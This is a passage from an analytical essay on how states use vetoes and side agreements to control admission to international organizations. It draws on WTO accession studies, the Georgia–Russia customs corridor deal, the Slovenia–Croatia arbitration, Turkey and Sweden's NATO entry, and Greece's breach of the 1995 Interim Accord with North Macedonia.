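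Countries that voted more like the United States in the UN General Assembly applied sooner and completed negotiations faster. Davis and Wilf estimate that a country at the upper quartile of voting similarity was 23 percentage points more likely than one at the lower quartile to have applied in its first year of eligibility, and that the gap peaked at 32 points in the thirty-ninth year. They estimate that the same difference in voting also goes with a roughly 50% higher chance of completing negotiations in any given year. Neither general openness to trade nor the share of trade with existing members had a consistent effect at either stage.

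Countries with more allies in the organization applied sooner but did not clearly negotiate faster. Davis and Wilf note that many allies had joined as founders or as former colonies of members and so never had to negotiate.

Until the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995, the former colonies could join without negotiations or a vote, so no incumbent could block them. Yet those politically closer to the members still applied sooner. Part of the link between alignment and membership must therefore come from the states' own choices.

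Some of those choices may reflect the veto. Stone suggests that states opposed to the United States may not apply to the WTO because they expect a refusal, and Davis and Wilf say that states may delay if they foresee hard negotiations. If so, the record of applications understates the veto's effect. For example, if ten states want to join, four don't apply because they expect a veto, and incumbents block one of the other six, then only 17% of applicants are blocked, although vetoes have kept out half of the states that wanted to join.

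Davis and Wilf's case histories show that incumbents helped friends as well as obstructing rivals. In the 1950s the United States wanted Japan in the GATT and offered tariff cuts to other members who agreed to lower theirs on Japanese goods. South Korea joined in 1967 after only three working party meetings, and the United States dropped its demands on car imports during the negotiations. Communist Poland joined the same year and kept its planned economy, when Washington hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow. China was making quick progress towards membership until 1989, when members suspended the talks over the Tiananmen Square massacre.

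The United States led in most of these cases, so politicized admissions may mainly reflect the power of leading states. They may instead arise because formal rules let weak states extract payments, and Stone thinks Davis leaves this question open. The statistics fit the first explanation better, since a single alliance with the leading member makes such a large difference. But they were not designed to detect a small state that uses its veto once, against a neighbour.

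### Are vague criteria deliberate?

Davis's claim that founders want vague criteria comes from *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), which builds on both studies. Myhasiuk (2025), in another review, reports that nearly 80% of the 322 charters in the book set up selective clubs. In the 1980s, South Korea showed interest in one such club, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. Davis recounts to Genieser in *Members Only* that a Korean official told her the OECD had politely called itself an exclusive club and given no clear reason why Korea did not qualify. Korea joined in 1996, after it had become a democracy and the Cold War had ended.

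The charters show that discretion is common, but they are weaker evidence that founders intended it. Founders may also write vague criteria because they cannot agree on precise ones or cannot foresee who will apply. The reason hardly matters to an applicant, since an incumbent can exploit a vague rule either way.

A harder question for the book is why members would keep rivals out, since, as Carnegie observes, they might do better to admit them. Membership could restrain a rival, give it economic reasons to avoid conflict and accustom its officials to the organization's norms. Her earlier research found that rivals gain the most economically from joining the same organization, because they have the most trouble cooperating outside one. But a rival may also grow stronger through membership, break the rules or obstruct decisions from within. Members could reduce some of these risks by changing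 the organization first, for example with tighter secrecy rules, closer monitoring or smaller groups for sensitive work. Carnegie asks when leading states admit rivals and when they exclude them, which the general tendency described in the book does not settle.

She also suggests that the theory may fit Western-led organizations better than Chinese ones. Gutner (2024), reviewing *Discriminatory Clubs*, develops this point using the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created. Its 57 founding members included Britain, France, Germany and India, none of them aligned with China on security. The bank is open to any member of the World Bank's main lending arm or of the Asian Development Bank. Gutner writes that political alignment may explain why the United States and Japan stayed out, but not why China opened membership to so many countries. The case also counts against the claim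 about founders, because China, the leading founder, gave up much of its discretion over who could apply.

Davis did not address this objection when she restated her argument in September 2025. She described the bank as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions, and predicted that China would favour its friends if it led future enlargements. She is more cautious elsewhere. Gutner notes that in the book's conclusion Davis treats alignment as one prominent criterion among several, and Davis says in the interview with Genieser that vague rules leave room for many conditions besides security ties.

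## Side agreements that lift a block: Georgia and Russia, and two comparisons

Georgia, a country of about four million people, blocked Russia's entry into the WTO from 2006 until November 2011. It lifted its block in return for a side agreement, a separate deal between an incumbent and an applicant. Russia joined in 2012, but the customs monitoring it promised Georgia has apparently still not begun.

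### How a customs dispute became a veto

Russia applied in June 1993, according to USTR's *Russian Federation*, a US government history of the application. Georgia applied later but joined in 2000, which gave it a say over Russia's terms. The two countries finished their market access talks in May 2004, so tariffs were probably not the reason for the block two years later.

The border is a more likely reason. Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which both border Russia, broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. Most governments regard them as Georgian territory, but goods could move between them and Russia without going through Georgian customs.

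In autumn 2006, Russia was keeping out Georgian wine and had cut transport and postal links after Georgia briefly detained four Russian officers on spying charges. Dawn reported that Georgia told the chair of Russia's working party in a letter that it could not hold any meeting of the group in these circumstances. In November, according to RFE/RL (2006), a US-funded broadcaster, Georgia asked for control of two customs posts in return for lifting its block, one between Russia and Abkhazia and one at the Roki tunnel between Russia and South Ossetia.

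In April 2008, after President Vladimir Putin ordered direct economic relations with both regions, Georgia halted the Geneva talks and also demanded that Russia cancel the order. Tashkevich, in *Georgia blocks Russia WTO membership talks*, named only Georgia and Saudi Arabia as clearly withholding consent at that point. Georgia also stayed away from the June round, according to Caucasian Knot's *Georgia refuses to negotiate Russia's accession to WTO* (2008). In August the two countries fought a five-day war. Russia then recognised both regions as independent states, and the two governments broke off diplomatic relations.

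Switzerland has since represented each country's interests in the other. In December 2010, at both countries' request, it agreed to mediate over the WTO as well, according to the Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011). The talks opened in March 2011, and The Moscow Times (2011) reported in June that they had made no progress. OSW (2011), a research institute in Warsaw, wrote that in October Georgia was still demanding that its own or international officers control the Abkhaz and South Ossetian stretches of the border.

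By then Georgia was one of the few members still holding out. The United States had resolved most of its issues with Russia in 2010, and the EU settled its last ones on 21 October 2011. In *Georgian Ambassador on WTO Deal with Russia*, Tchiaberashvili (2011), then Georgia's ambassador in Geneva, says Russian officials claimed publicly that Russia could join without Georgia's agreement and urged other members to take the same position. He adds that the United States and the EU repeatedly told Russia it had to reach terms with Georgia. Members therefore did not use the two-thirds vote, even to admit the largest economy outside the organization.

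The same governments also wanted Russia admitted, and Georgia depended on their support. OSW's *Russian-Georgian compromise allows Russia's accession to WTO* considers their attitude the key to Georgia's willingness to settle. When news of the compromise came, the president of the European Commission said the EU would keep working towards a free trade area with Georgia. Georgia therefore had something to gain from the EU as well as from Russia.

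The Swiss president, Micheline Calmy-Rey, travelled to both countries at the end of October to clear up the last differences. The two governments signed on 9 November, and the working party adopted Russia's terms the next day. Ministers approved them in December.

### Three corridors and no place names

Georgia could not accept a customs post between itself and Abkhazia, because that would treat the line as an international border. Russia had recognised Abkhazia as a state and would not allow Georgian officers at Abkhazia's border with Russia. Caucasian Knot cites Calmy-Rey as saying that Swiss diplomats suggested customs corridors instead of fixed posts.

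The *Agreement between the Government of Georgia and the Government of the Russian Federation* sets out three such corridors without naming a single place in them. It marks their edges with map coordinates, and its data form identifies the customs terminals by the letters A to F. Civil.ge's *Georgia-Russia WTO Deal in Details* (2011), by a Georgian news service, works out where the corridors run:

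- Corridor 1 follows the Abkhaz coast for about 190 kilometres, from near Adler in Russia to Zugdidi in Georgia.
- Corridor 2 crosses South Ossetia, from near the Russian village of Nar through the Roki tunnel to Gori in Georgia.
- Corridor 3 is a rectangle of about 1.5 by 5.5 kilometres at Upper Lars, on the part of the border that nobody disputes.

Suppose a lorry carries flour from Russia to western Georgia along the coast. At the terminal near Adler, Russian officials clear it under Russian law while employees of a private company watch. The customs service sends the shipment details to a shared electronic platform that the company can read. If the load looks suspicious, the company can recommend that the officials open it. The lorry then gets an electronic seal, and a satellite system tracks it through the corridor. At the other end, Georgian officials clear it in the same way, with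 the company present. Every month both governments send trade totals to a WTO database, and the company audits them.

The terminals stand at the ends of the corridors, so the monitors never have to enter Abkhazia or South Ossetia. There are no posts on the line between either region and the rest of Georgia. But the data form also has a field for the country of destination, and the agreement does not specify what to enter for a load bound for Sukhumi, the Abkhaz capital.

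Switzerland, the neutral third party, selects the company after consulting both sides, and the company reports to Switzerland. Switzerland runs the trust fund through which the two sides pay, and sits with them on a Joint Committee that supervises the work. The company may not employ Russians or Georgians for its main tasks. If the committee cannot settle a dispute within a month, either government can take it to binding arbitration without the other's consent. The agreement took effect on the day Russia joined the WTO. It provides for a review every three years and contains no clause on withdrawal.

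Georgia gave up its veto over Russia's admission in exchange for this agreement. The written terms are strong, but carrying them out depends on both governments at every step. Each government signs its own contract with the company and pays for the work on its own territory, so either can stop the monitoring by not signing or not paying.

### Was the demand unrelated to trade?

WTO rules cover customs administration and require members to publish their trade regulations and apply them uniformly. Tchiaberashvili argued that Georgia asked only for these rules to apply along its whole border with Russia. Russia called the demand political.

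Russia's description fits the earlier versions of the demand better than the last one. Georgian control of the two posts would have put Georgian officials back on territory Georgia had lost. The April 2008 condition concerned Russia's relations with the two regions, and the WTO does not decide who governs a territory.

The agreement does not mention Russia's ban on Georgian wine and mineral water, which also suggests that trade was not Georgia's main concern. Both products were among Georgia's largest export earners, and the ban was still in force when Alexseev (2012), in *Crossing Borders, Validating Sovereignty*, examined the agreement. He expected Russia to defend the ban under the WTO's health exemptions. A government thinking mainly of its exporters would have asked for an end to the ban. However, Georgia may have expected WTO rules to deal with it once Russia was bound by them, and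 Tchiaberashvili did write that a rule-abiding Russia would be easier to deal with.

Georgia's demand is probably best understood as a territorial claim expressed as a customs request. President Mikheil Saakashvili celebrated the deal as the first international monitoring of goods within Georgia's recognised borders, and his foreign ministry stressed that it covered Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

Even so, having to express its claim in trade terms seems to have led Georgia to ask for less. Tchiaberashvili wrote that a member that vetoes without a well-founded reason damages its reputation, and he attributed Georgia's success partly to stating its demands in line with WTO principles. Those principles could support a request for information about trade much better than the request for Georgian officers at the Roki tunnel, which Georgia dropped.

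### After Russia joined

The two governments disagreed about the deal within weeks. On 23 December 2011 the Russian diplomat Alexander Lukashevich gave his ministry's interpretation of it, which Alexseev analyses. Lukashevich argued that the deal treated Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent customs territories, because Russia would report trade through the two regional corridors separately. He added that it did not cover non-trade shipments, which Alexseev takes to mean military ones. Georgia would not see the company's data if Russia restricted them, and neither signatory was responsible for keeping the electronic seals working inside the regions, because the regions had not signed.

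Georgia and Russia interpreted the position of the terminals differently. Georgia took their placement outside the regions to mean that no customs border separated the regions from the rest of the country. Russia took it to mean that goods crossed a third territory between leaving Russian customs and entering Georgian customs. The coordinates let both governments sign without settling which reading was right.

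Preparations took more than six years. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, talks about the South Ossetian corridor made no progress until a landslide renewed interest in it. The route is wider than the mountain pass that most lorries use, and safer in winter. Some Georgians opposed the idea, arguing that closer business links would give Moscow leverage. A December 2017 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment rejected this argument on the ground that the two countries had always traded, even under the fiercely anti-Russian Saakashvili.

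Georgia hired the Geneva inspection company SGS that month, as Civil.ge's *Tbilisi Signs Contract on Georgia-Russia Trade Monitoring* (2017) reported. Russia signed its own contract in May 2018. In February 2019 the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs announced in *Switzerland’s Good Offices* (2019) that all the conditions for implementing the agreement were in place. The Joint Committee met for the first time the next day and referred the unresolved issues to a working group, according to the department's *First meeting of the Joint Committee supervising the implementation of the agreement* (2019).

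The old disagreement returned at once. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Karasin, said the agreement was forcing Georgia to recognise the two regions as independent customs territories, according to Caucasian Knot's *Georgia denies opening of customs posts in Abkhazia and South Ossetia* (2019). Georgia's foreign minister called Russian media reports of this kind disinformation, according to Civil.ge's *Switzerland Says ‘Conditions for Implementation of Russian-Georgian Customs Agreement in Place’* (2019). Later that month Zurab Abashidze, Georgia's envoy for relations with Russia, told Interfax (2019) that monitoring would not have started by the time the preparatory period ended on 1 March. He and Karasin were still discussing the agreement in late 2021, according to Report.ge.

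JAMnews' *In Abkhazia, Russia is opening a customs terminal for transit from Georgia* quotes Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, as saying in December 2025 that the matter had been suspended since the signing and that Georgia had taken no steps. He exaggerated, since his own party was in power when Georgia hired SGS, but he confirmed that no monitoring was under way. He was answering a journalist's question about a customs terminal on the Abkhaz side of the Enguri river, near the southern end of Corridor 1. DFWatch's *Secretive Enguri terminal project enters final phase* reported that construction of the terminal was about 80% complete.

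That terminal is a private venture of Abkhaz and Russian business owners, separate from the Swiss arrangement and intended mainly for goods from third countries. Goods from Georgia face a further obstacle because Abkhaz presidential decrees ban trade with Georgia. Abkhaz experts in JAMnews' *'Covert imports into Russia from Georgia via Abkhazia'* therefore consider transit absurd unless the authorities repeal the decrees.

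Meanwhile, Russia has drawn both regions closer to its own customs system. Apsnypress, the Abkhaz press agency, reports in *ГТК Абхазии и ФТС России подписали Протокол о взаимном признании результатов* (2026) that Russia and Abkhazia signed a protocol in September 2026 on recognising each other's customs checks. Russia's parliament has also ratified an agreement with South Ossetia that provides for free movement of goods, according to Georgia Today. As checks at these borders become lighter, a monitor will have less to observe.

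Trade between Russia and Georgia has grown anyway. At talks in Minsk in November 2026, Russian officials described measures to increase imports of Georgian wine and farm produce, as Kommersant's *В МИД РФ сообщили о новых договоренностях с Грузией по расширению торговли* (2026) reports. Lorries use Upper Lars, the only working land crossing, where queues have lasted up to two weeks, according to DFWatch. Both governments can now trade without the agreement, which may explain why neither presses for it.

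### Slovenia and Croatia: sending the dispute to a tribunal

Slovenia and Croatia never agreed on their sea border after leaving Yugoslavia in 1991. Slovenia has a short coast on the Bay of Piran and wanted a direct route to the high seas, which Croatian waters could cut off. Slovenia joined the EU in 2004, and in December 2008 it blocked much of Croatia's accession talks, arguing that Croatia had prejudged the border in documents it submitted. The block lasted about ten months.

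The border had little to do with Croatia's readiness for membership, although the EU has an interest in not importing territorial disputes. In November 2009 the two prime ministers signed an agreement in Stockholm that sent the border dispute to five arbitrators. Slovenia agreed to lift its reservations about Croatia's accession talks. Both countries promised to accept the award as binding and to carry it out within six months. They also agreed that nothing either had done since June 1991 would count in its favour, so neither could gain by changing the situation on the ground.

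The arbitration deadlines started only when Croatia signed its accession treaty in December 2011. This protected Croatia from an unfavourable award during the talks. It also meant that the award would probably come after Croatia had joined, when Slovenia could no longer block its entry.

Slovenia could still block Croatia's accession by refusing to ratify the treaty. In 2013 it held up ratification over a separate dispute about the claims of Croatian savers against a failed Slovenian bank from the Yugoslav period. The two governments signed a memorandum on the bank in March, Slovenia ratified in April, and Croatia joined on 1 July.

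In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of Slovenia's appointed arbitrator discussing the tribunal's deliberations with a Slovenian official. Both resigned, and Croatia announced that it was leaving the arbitration. In 2016 the tribunal, with new members, ruled that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that the breach did not entitle Croatia to end it. Its final award of June 2017 gave Slovenia roughly three quarters of the bay and a corridor through Croatian waters in which ships could travel freely to and from Slovenia.

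Croatia rejected the award. Slovenia sued Croatia at the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in January 2020 that it had no jurisdiction. The EU was not a party to the arbitration agreement, so the court could not enforce the agreement as EU law.

Croatia's complaint about the arbitrator was serious, and a government with no interest in the result might also have made it. But in 2015 Croatia could leave the arbitration without risking its EU membership. If the recordings had appeared in 2010, it would have had strong reasons to accept a replacement arbitrator and continue.

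### Turkey, Finland and Sweden: concessions before the vote

Turkey withheld its final vote until it had received much of what it wanted. Its main complaint in 2022 was that Sweden and Finland tolerated supporters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the EU and the United States list as terrorist. The complaint was partly relevant to NATO, which regards terrorism as a threat and whose members have reason to expect help against it. Turkey's demands that the two countries hand over particular exiles were harder to connect with collective defence.

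In the memorandum of 28 June 2022, Finland and Sweden promised not to support the PKK's Syrian affiliates or the movement of the exiled preacher Fethullah Gülen. They confirmed that they had no national arms embargoes against Turkey and agreed to handle its extradition requests "expeditiously and thoroughly". The memorandum required extraditions to follow the European Convention on Extradition and did not name anyone to be extradited. But President Erdoğan announced that Sweden had promised to hand over 73 people. In December 2022, Sweden's Supreme Court blocked the extradition of a journalist he had asked for by name.

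Sweden did what it could to meet Turkey's demands. It resumed arms exports to Turkey, amended its constitution to allow tighter limits on groups involved in terrorism, and made it a crime from June 2023 to take part in a terrorist organization. Turkey let Finland join NATO in April 2023 but still held up Sweden's membership. At the July summit, besides its pledge on Turkey's EU application, Sweden agreed to a bilateral security arrangement with Turkey, and NATO agreed to create a post of special coordinator for counter-terrorism.

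The largest concession came from the United States, which allowed Turkey to buy F-16 fighters and upgrades worth up to $23 billion. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership on 23 January 2024, and the State Department notified Congress of the sale three days later. Canada also ended its freeze on exporting drone parts to Turkey. Hungary was the last ally to ratify, in February, three days after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighter jets. Sweden joined on 7 March.

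### What makes a side agreement hold

Neutral wording makes an agreement easier for governments to sign, but it works best when a third party can later decide what the words mean. The Swedish memorandum provided for no third party to do this, so Turkey could withhold ratification until Sweden did more. Georgia and Russia provided for arbitration, but neither is known to have used it. Georgia had reason to doubt that an award would help. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated report on the conflict in Georgia* (2026) records that Russia had not paid the compensation the European Court of Human Rights awarded over the 2008 war, which with interest came to about €149 million by September 2025.

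An outside guarantor needs something to withhold from a party that breaks the agreement. Switzerland had little means of enforcing the deal, since it could choose a company and chair a committee but could not delay Russia's membership once the WTO had approved it. Switzerland also had its own reasons to finish the deal. During the mediation, it settled a dispute with Russia over hallmarks on watches and obtained equal treatment with EU airlines for Swiss carriers over Russian territory.

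A guarantor can also lose a party's trust. After Switzerland adopted EU sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow on the grounds that it was no longer neutral, as Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* reports. Switzerland still provides good offices to Russia, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The monitoring had stalled well before the sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have caused its failure, but they make a revival harder. The United States was a much stronger guarantor for Turkey because it controlled the jets.

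The timing of each obligation seems to matter most. Sweden changed its laws while Turkey could still refuse it, whereas Russia and Croatia had to meet their obligations mainly after joining, and neither did. In the earlier example, an incumbent could obtain a concession worth 50 in return for its consent. If there is only a 40% chance that the applicant will deliver it after joining, the promise is worth 20 on the day of the vote. Within a month of the signing, Tchiaberashvili wrote that it was difficult to answer sceptics who expected Russia not to comply. Three cases cannot prove a rule, especially since Russia and Croatia had other reasons for refusing, but an applicant clearly has less reason to comply once it has joined.

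An obligation could remain enforceable after the vote if it were part of the applicant's terms of admission. Commitments in a WTO accession package can be enforced through the WTO's dispute procedure, which can authorise trade retaliation. The corridor agreement left disputes to separate arbitration, with no such penalty. Slovenia had the same problem when the EU's court declined to enforce an agreement outside EU law. But including such an obligation in the terms of admission would make the organization responsible for a bilateral dispute that other members may not want to police.

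The other solution is for the applicant to perform first, which shifts the risk to it, as Sweden found when Turkey came back with new requests. Turkey and the United States reduced this problem by making their last concessions within days of each other. Turkey sent its ratification and Washington released the sale to Congress, so neither had to rely on the other's promise for long.

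## Promises not to block: Greece, Bulgaria and North Macedonia

A no-block pledge is an incumbent's binding promise not to oppose another state's admission. It places the obligation on the incumbent, whereas Sweden, as an applicant, had to change its laws before Turkey would approve its admission to NATO. Greece made this promise to North Macedonia in 1995, broke it in 2008, and in 2011 lost a court case over the breach. North Macedonia still had to change its name to join NATO. Bulgaria, which was not bound by Greece's promise, then blocked North Macedonia's talks with the European Union.

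### A provisional name and a promise

North Macedonia became independent from Yugoslavia in 1991 as the Republic of Macedonia, and applied to join the UN in July 1992. Greece objected, mainly because of the name. Macedonia is also the name of a wider region that includes much of northern Greece, and Greek governments feared that a state called Macedonia would lay claim to it. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) records that Greece also said it would stop opposing the application once the two sides had settled the matter.

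The demand had some connection with the UN's work, since the Security Council agreed that the dispute needed to be settled to keep relations in the region peaceful. But the UN Charter does not make a state's name a condition of admission, and in 1948 the same court had advised that members may not add conditions of their own.

In April 1993 the UN Security Council recommended admitting what is now North Macedonia under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", until its government and Greece's agreed on a permanent one. The General Assembly admitted it the next day. Provisional names have also helped other disputed applicants join international organizations.

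North Macedonia joined several UN agencies but failed to get into a number of other organizations to which Greece already belonged. Greece kept up the pressure in February 1994 by restricting trade with North Macedonia. The two governments settled part of the dispute in the Interim Accord of September 1995. To avoid either disputed name, the accord calls Greece "the Party of the First Part" and North Macedonia "the Party of the Second Part".

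In Article 11 of the accord, Greece agreed "not to object" to North Macedonia's membership of any international organization to which Greece belonged. It could still object if the organization was going to use a name for North Macedonia other than the provisional one. In return, North Macedonia removed from its flag an ancient symbol that Greece regards as its own. It also declared that its constitution gave it no right to interfere in other countries on behalf of people who were not its citizens. Both sides promised to keep negotiating about the name. Either could take a dispute about the accord, except one over the name itself, to the International Court of Justice.

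Greece kept its promise for more than twelve years. By 2008 North Macedonia had joined at least 15 organizations to which Greece belonged, each time under the provisional name and without a Greek objection. Greece had been keeping its neighbour out of such organizations before the 1995 accord, so the accord probably caused the change.

### The Bucharest summit

NATO membership mattered more. In 2007 Greece told its allies in a memorandum that settling the name dispute would be "the decisive criterion" for its consent to inviting North Macedonia. It also softened its position that year, saying it would accept a compound name containing "Macedonia". In March 2008 the UN mediator proposed "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", after the country's capital. North Macedonia was willing to put this name to a referendum, but Greece rejected the proposal.

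In Bucharest in April 2008, NATO's leaders invited Albania and Croatia to join and announced that they would invite North Macedonia once it and Greece had agreed on a name. Greece had probably let North Macedonia's earlier applications through because no country would change its name to enter a minor organization. North Macedonia might change its name to join NATO or the EU, and once it was in both, Greece would have had little left to withhold.

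North Macedonia sued in November 2008. Three years later the court found, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken Article 11.

### Judging Greece without judging NATO

Greece argued that NATO had made the decision collectively, and that the court had no jurisdiction over NATO or its other members. It relied on the Monetary Gold rule, named after a 1954 case. Under that rule, the court will not decide a dispute if the legal interests of an absent state are its very subject.

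The court replied that North Macedonia was complaining about what Greece had done before the decision, not about the decision itself. Both sides also agreed that Article 11 was an obligation of conduct, meaning that Greece had promised not to object but had not guaranteed that its neighbour would be admitted. The court therefore did not have to decide how much the Greek objection had contributed to the outcome. Greece would have broken its promise even if other allies had doubted North Macedonia's army and would have refused anyway. But the same reasoning limited the victory, because the court never found that the breach had kept North Macedonia out of NATO.

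Greece also argued that the case was about the name, which the accord excluded from the court's jurisdiction. The court held that the accord excluded only the choice of a permanent name. Under a broader exclusion, it could have heard almost no disputes about the accord, since most of them involve the name. The court also rejected the argument that a ruling would have no practical effect. The accord was still in force and the NATO application was still open, so a ruling could affect what Greece did next.

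### An objection without a vote

NATO has no formal voting procedure, so Greece argued that it could not have vetoed anything. It claimed that a state objects only through a specific negative act, such as a vote against, and not by withholding support from a consensus. The court found nothing in Article 11 that limited Greece's promise to organizations that vote. Under Greece's interpretation, the promise would have had almost no effect in any organization that decides by consensus.

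North Macedonia had to prove that Greece had objected, which was easy because Greek leaders had said so publicly. The foreign minister said in March 2008 that without a compromise "we will block their accession". At the end of the summit, the prime minister told the Greek public that North Macedonia was not joining "due to Greece's veto". Greece later described such statements as comments on whether North Macedonia met NATO's criteria, but the court found that they went well beyond that.

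A public commitment strengthens a bargaining position, as Muthoo's theory explains, so Greek leaders had good reason to speak as they did, but their statements were later used as evidence against them. A government that wanted to break a pledge without being caught could say for years that it was still studying the request, as the United States did with Iran's WTO application. The applicant would then have much less evidence to show a court.

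The court also did not decide whether Article 11 would have allowed Greece to object for a reason other than the name, because Greece had never claimed to have done so. If it did allow this, an incumbent could hide its real grievance and cite another reason, such as the applicant's weak courts.

### Greece's defences

Greece had kept a limited right to object, and its main textual argument rested on that right. NATO would have used the provisional name, but North Macedonia intended to keep calling itself the Republic of Macedonia at NATO meetings. Greece argued that the country was therefore "to be referred to" by a name other than the provisional one.

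The court thought this phrase was a poor description of a country naming itself. The accord was explicit where it required North Macedonia to change its behaviour, as with the flag. A memorandum from the same period even provided for the country to use its own name in dealings with Greece. North Macedonia had also used that name in all 15 organizations. Greece could point to only one complaint it had made about this, which concerned the Council of Europe and came nine years after North Macedonia joined.

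Greece next invoked Article 22, under which the accord does not affect rights and duties from earlier treaties. The North Atlantic Treaty gives every member a say over new members, and Greece first argued that this right overrode its promise. But incumbents nearly always have such a right, so the argument would have made the promise meaningless. Greece then narrowed its claim to a duty to object when an applicant fails NATO's criteria, which include good relations with neighbours. The court found nothing in the treaty that required Greece to object, and did not decide whether such a duty would have overridden Greece's promise.

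Finally, Greece argued that North Macedonia had broken the accord first. It offered three legal grounds on which this might excuse its own breach:

- a general principle that one party need not perform if the other does not;
- the right to suspend a treaty after a serious breach;
- the right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop a breach.

Greece presented all three as requiring an earlier breach and a link between that breach and the objection at Bucharest. It complained about schoolbooks, billboards showing an altered Greek flag, the renaming of Skopje's airport and the way its neighbour had negotiated. The court found one proven breach, an army regiment's use of the banned symbol in 2004. The use ended that year, and nothing suggested that Greece was responding to it in 2008.

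### A declaration and no order

North Macedonia had asked the court to declare that Greece had broken the accord and to order Greece not to do so again. The court made the declaration but did not issue the order. It reasoned that it must presume a state's good faith, and so had no reason to suppose that Greece would repeat conduct the court had declared wrongful.

Only Budislav Vukas, the judge North Macedonia had chosen for the case, voted for the order. Later events support him to some extent. At their Chicago summit in May 2012, NATO's leaders, including Greece's, repeated that North Macedonia could be invited once the name was settled. An order might not have changed this, since the accord already bound Greece, but it would have made a further objection a breach of the judgment as well. The UN Charter allows a winning state to ask the Security Council for help when the loser does not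 carry out a judgment, but a declaration alone gave Greece little to carry out.

### The dissents

Emmanuel Roucounas, the judge chosen by Greece, was the only one to find no breach. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011) reports that he read the Security Council's prescription of the provisional name "for all purposes" as covering what the country called itself. He counted about 85 Greek protests since 1995 against the country's use of its constitutional name. He also argued that a member's view merges into the alliance's decision, so nobody can separate Greece's position from NATO's.

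His point about the protests is a fair answer to the majority, which had emphasized Greece's silence. His point about merged views is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with the Greek prime minister's account of the summit. If that point were right, no state could break a promise of this kind in an organization that works by consensus.

Judge Xue Hanqin voted with the majority on the breach but thought that the court should not have taken the case. She regarded Article 11 and the duty to negotiate about the name as parts of a single temporary bargain, which the court could not judge piece by piece. She also predicted that the ruling would have no practical effect on North Macedonia's membership and might harden both sides. The first prediction was right about NATO, but it is impossible to tell whether the ruling hardened either side's position, because the talks had already failed for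 sixteen years.

Two judges in the majority criticized the reasoning. Mohamed Bennouna thought that the court had avoided the main legal questions by relying on the facts. Bruno Simma wanted the court to rule that a state may withhold performance of a treaty only under the strict terms of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require a serious breach and set out a procedure. His point matters for any promise not to block, because an incumbent that could suspend its promise without notice, over any breach it alleged, could usually find a reason to do so.

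### The Prespa Agreement

The judgment did not entitle North Macedonia to an invitation. NATO still needed every ally's agreement, and Greece continued to withhold its own. Greece also blocked the country from opening membership talks with the EU, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended them every year from 2009 to 2014.

New governments in both countries reached a deal at Lake Prespa in June 2018. Greece's neighbour became the Republic of North Macedonia for all domestic and international purposes. In return, it kept "Macedonian" as the name of its language, and its citizens' nationality became "Macedonian/citizen of the Republic of North Macedonia". The compound name and the separate terms for the language and the citizens gave each side part of what it wanted, even though a name had seemed impossible to divide.

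The agreement arranged the steps so that neither side had to trust the other for long. Greece first let NATO issue a conditional invitation, in July 2018. Macedonian voters backed the deal by a large majority in a referendum that September, but turnout was about 37%, below the 50% needed for a valid result. The Macedonian government still took the deal to parliament, which changed the constitution in January 2019 with 81 of 120 votes, one more than necessary. Greece's parliament approved the agreement two weeks later by 153 votes out of 300, and in February Greece became the first country to ratify North Macedonia's entry into NATO. North Macedonia joined on 27 March 2020, almost twelve years after the Bucharest summit.

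North Macedonia thus gained its membership by making a concession that Greece had no right to demand under the Interim Accord. The 2011 judgment may have helped North Macedonia get better terms, but Greece had already accepted a compound name in 2007. In the Prespa Agreement, Greece again promised not to object to North Macedonia's membership of international organizations, this time under the new name.

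### Bulgaria's veto

North Macedonia applied to join the EU in March 2004 and became an official candidate in December 2005, according to the European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on North Macedonia* (2026). France held up the opening of talks in October 2019 because it wanted to reform the accession procedure first. In March 2020, the month North Macedonia joined NATO, the member states agreed to open the talks. In November 2020 Bulgaria refused to approve the negotiating framework, the document that sets the rules for the talks.

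The dispute is about history and identity. In 1992 Bulgaria became the first state to recognise North Macedonia's independence, but it has never recognised a separate Macedonian nation or language. According to Slobodna Bosna's *U USTAVU IMAJU BOŠNJAKE, SRBE I ALBANCE, ALI TO NIJE DOVOLJNO*, official Bulgarian historians regard both as largely creations of communist Yugoslavia after 1944, built on a Bulgarian foundation. People in Skopje see this as a denial of their right to exist as a nation.

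Careful wording had worked in 1999, when the two prime ministers signed a declaration in the official languages of both countries "according to their constitutions". This let North Macedonia say that Bulgaria had accepted its language, without Bulgaria having to call it a separate one. In 2017 the two countries signed a friendship treaty and set up a joint commission of historians. Bulgaria used its veto in 2020, when it could hold up something North Macedonia badly wanted.

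Bulgaria lifted its block in the summer of 2022 under a compromise brokered by France. Talks formally opened that July, but North Macedonia cannot open the first cluster, a group of related negotiating subjects, until it adds Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The preamble already names Albanians, Turks, Vlachs, Serbs, Roma and Bosniaks. About 3,500 people, roughly 0.2% of the population, called themselves Bulgarian in the last census.

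The compromise turned one member's demand into a condition set by the whole EU. The other governments and the EU institutions now press the applicant, whereas in Sweden's case Turkey's allies eventually pressed Turkey to let Sweden in. The Bulgarian news site Mediapool reported that António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told North Macedonia's prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, in June 2026 that his country had to carry out what it had agreed with Bulgaria. The European Parliament called for the constitutional amendments the same month, by 411 votes to 120 with 120 abstentions. The Commission also expects North Macedonia to carry out the Prespa Agreement and the 2017 treaty in full, according to ConstitutionNet's *European Commission report urges North Macedonia to recognize minorities in constitution* (2025). Greece and Bulgaria can therefore enforce a side agreement through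 the organization itself, at least until the applicant joins, which Georgia had no way to do.

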